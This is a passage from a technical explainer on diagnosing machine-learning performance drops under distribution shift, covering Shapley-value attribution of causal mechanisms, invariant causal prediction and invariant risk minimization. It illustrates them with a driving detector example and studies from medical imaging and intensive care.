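Without the division, the weight for lighting would also reflect the change in driving hours. To shift several mechanisms at once, the engineers multiply the weights for each one.

### Why the order matters

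The miss rate rises by 14 points, from 6% to 20%, when the engineers shift both the hours and the lighting. After the first step, it is 8% if they start with the hours and 10% if they start with the lighting.

| | Credit to hours | Credit to lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours first | 2 points | 12 points |
| Lighting first | 10 points | 4 points |
| Average | 6 points | 8 points |

Which change appears to matter more depends on the order. Each change alone adds little to the drop (2 and 4 points), and the other 8 points appear only when more night driving is combined with worse lighting. Each order attributes those 8 points to the mechanism that shifts last.

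The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds on joining, averaged over every order of joining. With $n$ mechanisms and $V(S)$ for the change in error when the set $S$ shifts, the credit for mechanism $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

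The credits always add up to the total change. A mechanism gets zero credit if it did not change or if its change had no effect on the error. A credit can be negative if the change reduced the error.

In driving, the combined effect of several changes often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested driving models in a simulator while changing the scenery, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Moving from countryside to city and from day to night each reduced performance by about 31%. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful.

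Averaging over orders is a convention, and some researchers reject it. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) also offers a version that uses a single order, shifting causes before their effects, which would attribute 2 points to the hours and 12 to the lighting. This version takes much less computation. With ten mechanisms, it requires the error under 11 distributions, compared with 1,024 for Shapley values.

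Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, go further and argue that Shapley values average over impossible orders when the graph fixes a single one. They work on sales figures, where price affects units sold. In their simulations, the ordered method came closer than Shapley values to the true contributions when both mechanisms changed. But they define the true contributions by the causal order, so the simulations cannot show that this definition is right. In the two-city example, both orders are possible. A city can replace its street lights without changing when people drive, even though the hour comes before the picture in every scene.

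The hybrids are more useful than either kind of credit for choosing a repair. Giving the new city the home city's lighting would cut its miss rate by 12 points, from 20% to 8%. Giving it the home city's driving hours instead would cut the rate by 10 points, to 10%. The Shapley values of 8 and 6 rank the repairs correctly here but understate how much each would help on its own.

### Tests with known and unknown causes

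Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on data they had changed themselves. In one test, networks sorted coloured images of handwritten digits into low and high numbers, and the colour matched the label 85% of the time. The graph included colour as a separate variable. When the researchers changed how often colour matched the label, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network (ERM) fell, and the method attributed the drop to $P(\text{colour} \mid \text{label})$. A network trained to do well on its worst-performing group barely used colour, and the method attributed almost no drop in its accuracy to the same change. The attribution therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

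In another test, they generated faces with nine adjustable attributes, such as lipstick and glasses, and altered the mechanisms behind one to six of them. The mechanisms with the largest credits matched the altered ones 72% to 100% of the time, depending on how many had changed. The scores for many changes are less impressive than they look, since picking six of nine at random would get about 67% right. Some altered mechanisms also had no effect on accuracy, so the method should not credit them.

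The researchers then trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from hospitals in the American Midwest, and tested it on data from hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the increase (29.5%) to age. After the researchers added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

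*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) extended the method to segmentation, in which a network outlines a region of an image. The networks outlined multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven expert annotators as the correct answers. In the paper's graph, scanning conditions affect the scan, and the scan and the annotator together affect the expert's outline. The graph therefore has an acquisition mechanism, which produces the scan, and an annotation mechanism, which produces the outline.

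In Experiment A, the researchers trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In Experiment B, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with the Dice coefficient, which is the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, and with the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections:

| | Mechanism | Contribution to Dice drop (%) | Contribution to F1 drop (%) |
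|---|---|---|---|
| A: new annotator | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| | Acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| B: new centre | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| | Acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

The mechanism the researchers meant to shift received the larger average credit in both experiments, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. But the spread exceeds the average in seven of the eight entries, so the ranking may well differ for a particular pair of annotators. Acquisition also received some credit in Experiment A. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest as an explanation that annotators may have labelled different sets of cases or changed their habits over time, though errors in the weights could also explain it.

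The formula that Gordaliza and colleagues print for the weights corrects for the sizes of the two datasets but does not divide by the odds given the direct causes. If their calculations used this formula, a change in the scans would have affected how much of the drop in accuracy was attributed to annotation. The study has no case with a known answer that could expose such an error, and Gordaliza and colleagues call for tests on synthetic data.

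### How far to trust the weights and the graph

Estimates of these credits can be far off when samples are small. Zhang and colleagues simulated a case in which the exact credit for a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs was 0.169. With 10,000 examples and the kind of classifier they used elsewhere, the estimate had a mean squared error of 0.014, which means a typical error of about 0.12, or 70% of the exact credit. With 50,000 examples, the typical error was below 0.05. The intensive-care study had only 250 patients from the South, and the lesion study had 53 patients in all.

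Quintas-Martinez and colleagues reduce the dependence on weights by adding a regression. In the simplest case, the regression learns from the old data how the outcome depends on the recorded variables, and the analyst averages its predictions over the new data. The analyst then adds a weighted average of the regression's errors on the old data. The resulting estimate is correct if either the regression or the weights are right, because this correction averages zero when the regression is right, whatever the weights are, and cancels the regression's bias when the weights are right.

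Neither helps unless the two datasets overlap, which is especially doubtful for whole images. If each dataset comes from a different camera and each camera leaves distinctive traces in its images, a classifier can tell the datasets apart perfectly, and no finite weights can make one match the other.

Dividing the credit among the wrong set of mechanisms can hide the cause altogether. In the digit test, Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing it among the separate distributions of colour, label and image. Colour received none, because each colour was as common as before and only its relation to the label had changed. Hidden confounders can also misdirect credit. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an unrecorded condition affects two variables, a change in the mechanism of one can make the mechanism of the other appear to have changed.

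Two recent methods need less causal knowledge. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) finds subgroups with decision trees, then uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the subgroups' sizes. It also reports how much of the change remains unexplained. For a 100-tree model that predicts breast cancer, this share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on which tree supplied the subgroups, and the tree with the smallest share was chosen. A small unexplained share means that the subgroups' contributions add up to nearly all of the change, but it does not show that the subgroups caused it. The method also explains changes in the average prediction, which can occur without any loss of accuracy.

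*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any sizeable subgroup suffers a large drop in performance, and then whether changes in a few variables could explain it. The method always changes the distribution of the inputs first and the distribution of the outcome given the inputs second, so its results depend on that order.

### Credit goes to distributions

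The 8 points attributed to lighting in the example measure the effect of a change in $P(X \mid T)$, the distribution of pictures at a given time of day. The engineers know that the streets are dark, but the calculation would have given the same 8 points if the cause had been headlight glare, a worse camera or wet roads. Zhang and colleagues' study of tumour images from five hospitals has the same limit. Its graph has one arrow, from image to label, because pathologists label the tissue by looking at the image. The method attributed most of the loss in accuracy between hospitals to $P(\text{image})$ and little to $P(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$. This suggests that the images differ in ways that matter to the model, but it doesn't show whether the stain, the scanner or the tissue is responsible.

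To attribute the drop to a particular feature, the analyst has to record that feature and include it separately in the graph, as Zhang and colleagues did with colour. The analyst must still find out why the feature's distribution changed. Singh and colleagues examined a model for predicting hospital readmissions whose accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Their tests suggested that the number of emergency visits contributed to the drop, through changes in both its distribution and its relation to readmission. They then checked how the data had been extracted and found that visits were counted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected the count, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

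## Testing which measured features stay predictive across environments

Unlike methods that attribute a drop in accuracy to different causes, invariant causal prediction (ICP) does not require a causal graph. It searches for the direct causes of a chosen target variable by testing which other measured variables predict it in the same way across several environments.

### Why direct causes predict in the same way

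The target's structural equation has only its direct causes, or parents, and noise on the right:

$$Y = f_Y(X_{\text{PA}(Y)}, \varepsilon_Y)$$

Suppose the environments differ in many ways, but $f_Y$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in all of them, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. Among cases where the direct causes have some fixed value $x$, the target equals $f_Y(x, \varepsilon_Y)$, which has the same distribution in every environment, even if $x$ occurs more often in some environments than in others. In the truck example, a city with twice as much night traffic would have more misses, but the detector would still miss 30% of the vehicles that pass at night.

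Other predictors have no such guarantee. An environment may change the equation for an effect of the target, or for the intermediate variable through which an indirect cause acts. Using only some of the direct causes is not enough either, because the omitted ones may vary between environments.

All this requires that no environment change the target's own mechanism. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), who introduced ICP in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that an analyst need not know which other variables the environments changed, or how.

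### A worked example

In the small model from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and in $Y$ has variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. There are three ways to predict $Y$ by linear regression:

- From $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1.
- From $X_2$ alone, it is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, or $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$.
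- From both, the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

| Predictors | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but its error is at least ten times that of the others. Anyone choosing the most accurate regression would use both variables and put nearly all the weight on $X_2$.

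Relying on $X_2$ can cause large prediction errors, even though its coefficients change little here. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments that replace the equation for $X_2$, for instance by setting $X_2$ to one million. The regression on both variables, fitted where $\sigma^2$ is 10, would then predict a $Y$ of about 909,000, although $Y$ still averages zero. The regression on $X_1$ would do no worse than before.

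### The procedure

ICP turns this comparison into a statistical test:

1. List every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one. Two variables give four subsets.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that the target, given those variables, has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Discard the subsets that the test rejects at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

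For linear models, Peters and colleagues offer a faster version of the second step. The analyst fits one regression to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. If the mean or variance of the residuals in one environment differs significantly from that in the others, the analyst rejects the subset.

The last step looks wasteful, since it throws away variables that appear in most of the passing subsets, but it gives ICP its guarantee. The set of true direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Hence

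$$P\bigl(\hat S \subseteq \text{PA}(Y)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\hat S$ is the reported set. Mistakes about the other subsets can only make the report shorter, so the analyst need not correct for the number of tests.

In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, Peters and colleagues found that ICP wrongly identified a variable as a cause in at most about 5% of datasets. Every competing method did so in at least 40% of datasets in some settings. ICP did less well at finding all the causes. It was the best method in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits noise that does not follow a bell curve, was best in 54.

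The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. Analysts can limit the size of the subsets or first screen for variables that help predict the target, though screening may discard a true cause. Several later methods avoid searching over subsets. Only two of the later methods reviewed in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) explicitly select subsets.

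### Why the answer can be empty

ICP often reports no causes. One reason is that the environments can be so alike that the target has the same distribution in all of them. The empty subset then passes the test, and since ICP reports only the features shared by every passing subset, it reports none. This always happens with a single environment.

ICP also returns an empty set if two subsets with no variable in common pass. For example, if drivers in every city switch their headlights on at dusk, the subset containing only night and the subset containing only headlights may both pass. ICP then returns neither variable, which is right because the data do not distinguish them.

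When no subset passes, Peters and colleagues also treat the result as empty, although *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) notes that, by mathematical convention, an intersection over no sets contains everything. More varied data may help in the first two situations, but when every subset fails, some assumption is wrong: an environment changed the target's mechanism, a cause is missing from the data, or the regression has the wrong form. An analyst should therefore report which subsets passed as well as their intersection. In a study of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made predictions only when at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

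### When the noise changes

The worked example violates ICP's assumptions because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. The coefficient on $X_1$ is stable, but the residual variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the correct subset fails ICP's test. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that matching residual distributions is unsuited to this case.

The result can be worse than an empty report. Fitting each regression to the pooled data, with equally many observations from each environment, gives these residual variances:

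| Subset | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.957 | 0.978 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.918 | 0.957 |

With 1,000 observations per environment, chance alone moves the ratio of two variances by about 6%. The test would easily reject the first two subsets, where the variance doubles, and would usually accept the last two, where it changes by 2% and 4%. The two accepted subsets share only $X_2$, which is an effect of the target, so ICP would wrongly report it as a cause. With unlimited data, the test would reject all four subsets.

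Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids this problem by requiring only that the best predictor be the same in every environment, even if the noise changes. Changes in noise can even help identify causes. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) keeps the functions fixed, lets the noise distributions change, and proves that three sufficiently different environments identify the whole causal graph if there are no hidden common causes and the observed values uniquely determine the noise values. This result does not apply to the worked example, which has only two environments and the same noise in $X_2$ in both. It also does not apply to a yes-or-no target, such as whether a detector misses a car, because many noise values lead to the same outcome.

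### Which sets are invariant

ICP's guarantee concerns false causes. It does not say which subsets would pass if the test made no errors. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, answers this with a theorem. Under two conditions on the environments, and provided that none of them alters the target's mechanism, the invariant sets are

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{inv}} = \{S : \text{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\; S \cap \text{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}$$

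where $\text{DE}(Y)$ stands for the descendants of $Y$, the variables it affects directly or indirectly. In words, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes and no descendants.

The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. Adding a variable that $Y$ does not affect keeps the set invariant, because such a variable gives no further information about $Y$ once the direct causes are known. So a set can pass the test even if some of its members are not causes of $Y$.

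Patel calls the two conditions parent activation and descendant activation. Under parent activation, any set that omits a direct cause predicts the target differently in at least two environments. Descendant activation requires the same of any set that contains a descendant. A repaired version of the worked example, in which the noise in $Y$ always has variance 10, shows what each condition does. The environments change the variance of $X_1$ from 10 to 20, the noise in $X_2$ from 1 to 5, or both:

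| What the environments change | Invariant sets | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ |
| Noise in $X_2$ only | $\emptyset$, $\{X_1\}$ | None |
| Both | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ |

When only $X_1$ changes, descendant activation fails, and a set containing an effect of $Y$ is invariant. The intersection of the invariant sets is still correct because they all contain $X_1$. When only the noise in $X_2$ changes, parent activation fails, the distribution of $Y$ stays the same, and ICP identifies no causes. ICP needs only parent activation to find the causes, but choosing a single invariant set to predict from also requires descendant activation.

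Parent activation can fail even when every direct cause changes. Patel notes that if the target's response levels off, a shift in one cause can hide the influence of the others. For example, if an environment is so dark that a detector misses everything, adding fog there makes no difference.

### Tests that reject the right answer

The guarantee of at most 5% false causes depends on a test that wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time. Patel checked several tests on simulated data with ten variables, five environments and known causes, and found that two natural designs failed badly.

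The first test groups observations for which a regression predicts similar values of the target, then compares the residuals across environments within each group. With linear mechanisms, it rejected the true set of causes in 49.3% of runs. Observations with the same predicted value can have quite different features, so the environments still differ within a group. By the argument behind ICP's guarantee, this error rate lowers the guaranteed probability of reporting no false causes from 95% to about 51%.

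The second test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the target and the environment from the features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors correlate. It rejected the true set every time, which leaves no guarantee. Patel attributes this to environments that differed so strongly that the features nearly identified which one an observation came from. This is the overlap problem again, in which large differences between environments make invariance informative but leave few comparable cases. Tuning probably mattered too, since weakening the regularization in the regressions cut the rate of false rejections to 13.3%.

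Patel settled on a test that groups observations by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its false rejection rates were 6.7%, 6.0% and 8.7% for three kinds of mechanism. With 150 runs each, chance could explain the excess over the nominal rate in the first two, but probably not in the third. The grouping also made the test less sensitive. When Patel added a descendant to the true set, the test detected it in 28% of runs, compared with 86% for a similar test without grouping.

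### Finding four causes among 1,000 variables

Patel also tested whole procedures on simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which four were direct causes of the target. The new method first screened the variables down to ten candidates, then tested subsets of up to four. These are the results at the largest sample size, 2,000, over eight runs. The overlap score divides the number of variables in both the reported and the true set by the number in either:

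| Method | Runs with exactly the right set | Overlap score | False causes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's test, smallest passing set | 3 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Patel's test, intersection | 2 of 8 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Linear ICP | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 0 of 8 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Linear IRMv1 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 4 |

The lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, selected all four causes in every run but also selected six other variables. Linear IRMv1, a simple form of the practical version of IRM, selected four variables per run, none of them a direct cause. The older linear ICP did at least as well as Patel's more elaborate test, so these results give no reason to prefer Patel's, though eight runs are too few to rank the two.

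Taking the intersection can still return false causes. At a sample size of 1,000, Patel's intersection rule returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run, which can happen when the test rejects the true set of causes. When no environment disturbed the direct causes, the rule's overlap score at the larger sample size fell from 0.41 to 0.03, mostly because it returned almost no features.

All these data came from models built to satisfy the assumptions or to violate one of them. Patel's attempts to build a benchmark with real data failed because the test was no longer calibrated.

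### Using the detector's error as the target

So far, the target has been an outcome in the world. An engineer who wants to know why a particular detector fails could instead use the detector's error as the target and scene attributes as candidate causes.

Several studies already treat errors as outcomes. Gansch and colleagues recommend having experts draw the causal graph and estimating the probabilities from data. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) likewise uses expert knowledge to connect missed objects to occlusion, weather, lighting and reflections. In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024), Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues instead learn the graph from data, with a model's prediction error as one of the variables. In a simulated example, they corrupted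 one input, which then disturbed a second. Their method correctly attributed the error to the first input, while five standard methods mostly attributed it to others, especially the second, which better predicted the target.

Shaowang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems*, looked for moments when errors and scene conditions change together. In surveillance video, a detector counted too few people as a group walked into a dark area. This suggests that darkness caused the error, but the people's position changed at the same moment. They also trained decision trees to predict from brightness, colour and edges whether the detector's count would be correct, too low or too high. A tree trained on two scenes scored 80.7% on those scenes but 34.1% on a third, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

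None of these studies tests for invariance across environments, and nobody appears to have run ICP on a perception model's errors. What follows is therefore untested reasoning.

Return to the detector that misses 30% of vehicles at night and 5% by day, whatever their type. City A supplies the original 1,000 vehicles, with most trucks at night. City B also has 200 trucks and 800 cars, but 160 of the trucks drive by day, and half the cars drive at night. The engineers compare the miss rates for every subset of the two attributes:

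| Candidate causes | City A | City B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 16% | No |
| Vehicle type | Trucks 25%, cars 7.5% | Trucks 10%, cars 17.5% | No |
| Time of day | Night 30%, day 5% | Night 30%, day 5% | Yes |
| Both | Night 30%, day 5% for each type | Night 30%, day 5% for each type | Yes |

Time of day is in both invariant sets, so ICP returns it. The engineers had to assume that the city affects misses only through the recorded attributes, but they didn't have to assume in advance that time of day was a confounder. If trucks drove only at night and cars only by day in both cities, vehicle type and time of day would each form an invariant set alone, and ICP would return nothing.

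One part of the invariance assumption is easier to meet here than in most applications. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) treats a performance measure as a fixed function of the true label and the prediction. If the engineers use the same version of the detector, with the same confidence threshold and rule for counting a miss, that part of the mechanism cannot change between cities. Other, unrecorded features of the images that affect detection can still change.

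### What the engineers would have to record

In the previous section's two-city comparison, the detector missed 10% of vehicles at night in its home city and 30% in the new one, where the streets were darker. Time of day alone would fail the test because it doesn't record how dark the streets are, but a measured light level might pass. The engineers should record physical conditions such as light, distance, occlusion and rain, not just broad categories that mean different things in different cities. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) warns that the test may fail when some direct causes are unobserved. A hidden condition is harmless if it is independent of the recorded causes and equally common in every environment, since it then acts as ordinary noise.

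An attribute that identifies the city passes the test by default. If vehicles drive on the left in one city and on the right in the other, all the vehicles driving on the left come from the same city, so there is no second city to compare them with. As a result, the report can list no causes at all, or, if a hidden condition makes the true causes fail the test, it can list driving side as the cause. The engineers should leave such attributes out.

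The engineers also need a record of every labelled object, detected or not, because they can't calculate miss rates from failures alone. The labels and attributes have to come from people or other sensors, because the detector's own estimate of an object's distance, for example, could depend on whether it detected the object. For the same reason, they can define environments by city, camera or month, but not by anything a miss might influence, such as whether a driver took over.

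Misses are yes-or-no outcomes, so ordinary linear regression is a poor fit. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends ICP to such outcomes, with logistic regression as one option, and provides free software. One of its tests uses the same covariance idea that failed in Patel's simulations. The paper proves that this test's error rate is correct in large samples under conditions on how the environments relate to the features, but engineers whose cities are very different should first try it on simulated data with known causes. Detecting all the causes may also be hard. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) reports that nonlinear versions of ICP have difficulty achieving high power when the target has more than two direct causes, and a detector's misses surely have more.

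Finally, each record needs to show which drive it came from. Peters and colleagues assume independent observations, but a video can show the same parked truck in hundreds of consecutive frames. Treating each frame as independent would make chance differences between cities look significant, so the test would reject the true causes too often. Taking one frame per vehicle would help, although vehicles from the same drive would still share the weather and the state of the lens.

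## Learning an invariant predictor from raw images

Invariant causal prediction needs a table of measured features, but a photograph contains only pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also compares environments, but it trains a network to compute the features from the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues released the method in July 2019 and revised the paper in March 2020, so later work cites it under both years.

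### Why subsets of pixels do not work

The most obvious obstacle is the number of subsets. The images in the best-known test of IRM have two colour channels of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022). That makes 392 inputs and about $10^{118}$ subsets.

Screening could shorten the list, but a pixel also has no fixed meaning. The same pixel can show a cow's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels, so a causal graph of the pixels would be of little use.

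Even a perfect search over sets of inputs could not isolate some features. Suppose each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and colour is the spurious feature. A red digit appears only in the red channel and a green digit only in the green channel, so any set of inputs that shows part of the digit also reveals its colour. Adding the two channels would remove the colour and keep the shape, but that requires a calculation on the pixels, and the search can only select them.

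IRM searches over such calculations. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a search through a continuous space of transformations. Training a neural network in the usual way, with many small adjustments to its weights, can perform this search.

### What counts as invariant

IRM divides a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the image into one or more numbers, and a classifier $w$ turns those numbers into a prediction, written $w \circ \Phi$. Let $R^e(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ in environment $e$. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

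$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

With squared error, or with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), the best classifier outputs the average label for each value of the representation. The definition then amounts to

$$E[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = E[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. If 80% of red digits have the label 1 in one environment and 90% in another, the best classifier based on colour differs between them, and colour fails the test.

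A representation that gives the same number for every image can pass, provided the labels are equally common everywhere, but it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the smallest error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

This problem is hard to solve directly because checking a single representation requires finding the best classifier in each environment, and the check must be repeated each of the thousands of times that training changes the representation.

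Simpler ways of using environments do not produce an invariant predictor. One is to minimize the error in the worst environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. If colour predicts better than shape in every training environment, it also does so in every weighted average, so this method still favours colour.

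Another approach, domain adaptation, makes the representation equally distributed in all environments. That can remove useful information. Suppose half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that is perfect in the first would have to call half the examples positive in both, so it could be right at most 60% of the time in the second. (The paper puts the limit at 20%, but 50% correct positives and 10% correct negatives are possible.)

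### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps. They begin by allowing violations of the constraint at a price:

$$\sum_{e} \bigl[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \bigr]$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the price.

The natural choice for $D$ is the distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier. For a linear classifier and squared error, least squares gives that classifier exactly:

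$$w^e_\Phi = E[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1} E[\Phi Y], \qquad D_{\text{dist}} = \lVert w - w^e_\Phi \rVert^2$$

This penalty behaves badly in the earlier model where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Suppose the environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$, the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales $X_2$, and $w$ is fixed at $(1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. For any nonzero $c$, the best classifier puts a weight of $0.909/c$ on the second component to undo the scaling. As $c$ approaches its ideal value of zero, that weight grows without limit, and so does the distance between the best classifier and $w$.

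Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives a better penalty:

$$D_{\text{lin}} = \lVert E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - E[\Phi Y] \rVert^2$$

The expression inside the bars is the average product of each component of the representation with the prediction error. It is zero exactly when $w$ satisfies the normal equations, the conditions for a least-squares optimum. In the example it gives a penalty of $100c^2$:

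| $c$ | Distance penalty | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training in small steps would follow the right-hand column down to zero. The distance penalty would push it the other way, towards more of $X_2$.

Multiplying the representation by 0.001 and the classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the new penalty by a factor of a million. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier and training only the representation. This doesn't limit which predictors can be learned, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

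They then show that the fixed classifier can be a single number. A linear predictor with coefficients $v$ is invariant, for some choice of representation and classifier, if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e$$

Scaling all the predictions slightly up or down must not reduce the error in any environment. The classifier can therefore be the constant $w = 1.0$, which makes the output of $\Phi$ the prediction.

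That seems too weak a check to find a cause, but in the example it is enough. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ passes in an environment if

$$\sigma^2(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

With one environment, an ellipse of coefficients satisfies the equations. With both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the equations hold only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. These two solutions are a predictor that always outputs zero and the correct regression on $X_1$, which has the smaller error. With more variables, the ellipsoids can intersect in several separate pieces, so the result of training depends on where it starts.

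The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. When $w$ is a single number, the expression inside $D_{\text{lin}}$ is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the environment's error with respect to $w$. Other losses have such a derivative too, which gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \bigl\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \bigr\rVert^2 \Bigr]$$

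If the network has several outputs, the same number multiplies all of them.

The original constraint allowed any classifier, whereas IRMv1 checks only rescalings of it. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could satisfy this check and still have a low error. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found such a predictor in a problem with two binary features.

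### Training and the penalty weight

The published code adds little to an ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of images from each environment and multiply the network's outputs by the dummy classifier, $w = 1.0$.
2. Compute the loss for each image.
3. Split each batch in half, and find the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ in each half.
4. Multiply the two derivatives to estimate the squared gradient.
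5. Add up the losses and the weighted penalties, and update the network but not $w$.

The split in step 3 prevents a bias. Squaring one noisy derivative would give a positive penalty on average even for a perfectly invariant predictor. The derivatives from the two halves have independent noise, which averages out of their product.

With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ordinary training (ERM). As $\lambda$ grows, invariance counts for more relative to training accuracy. Researchers usually fit the network with little or no penalty before switching to a large one. For its IRM runs, *DivIL* (2025) uses 190 warm-up steps and a penalty weight of about 91,257, a setting found by random search over 50 trials. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts with 400 steps of ERM and tries weights from 50 to 5,000.

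A warm-up makes sense because the predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty, so a heavy penalty from the start could stop the network from learning anything. But after training with ERM, the network may already rely on the spurious feature when the penalty is applied. In a simplified problem with two binary inputs, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* finds that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often passes through predictors with a higher penalized loss than either, and small downhill steps will not follow such a path.

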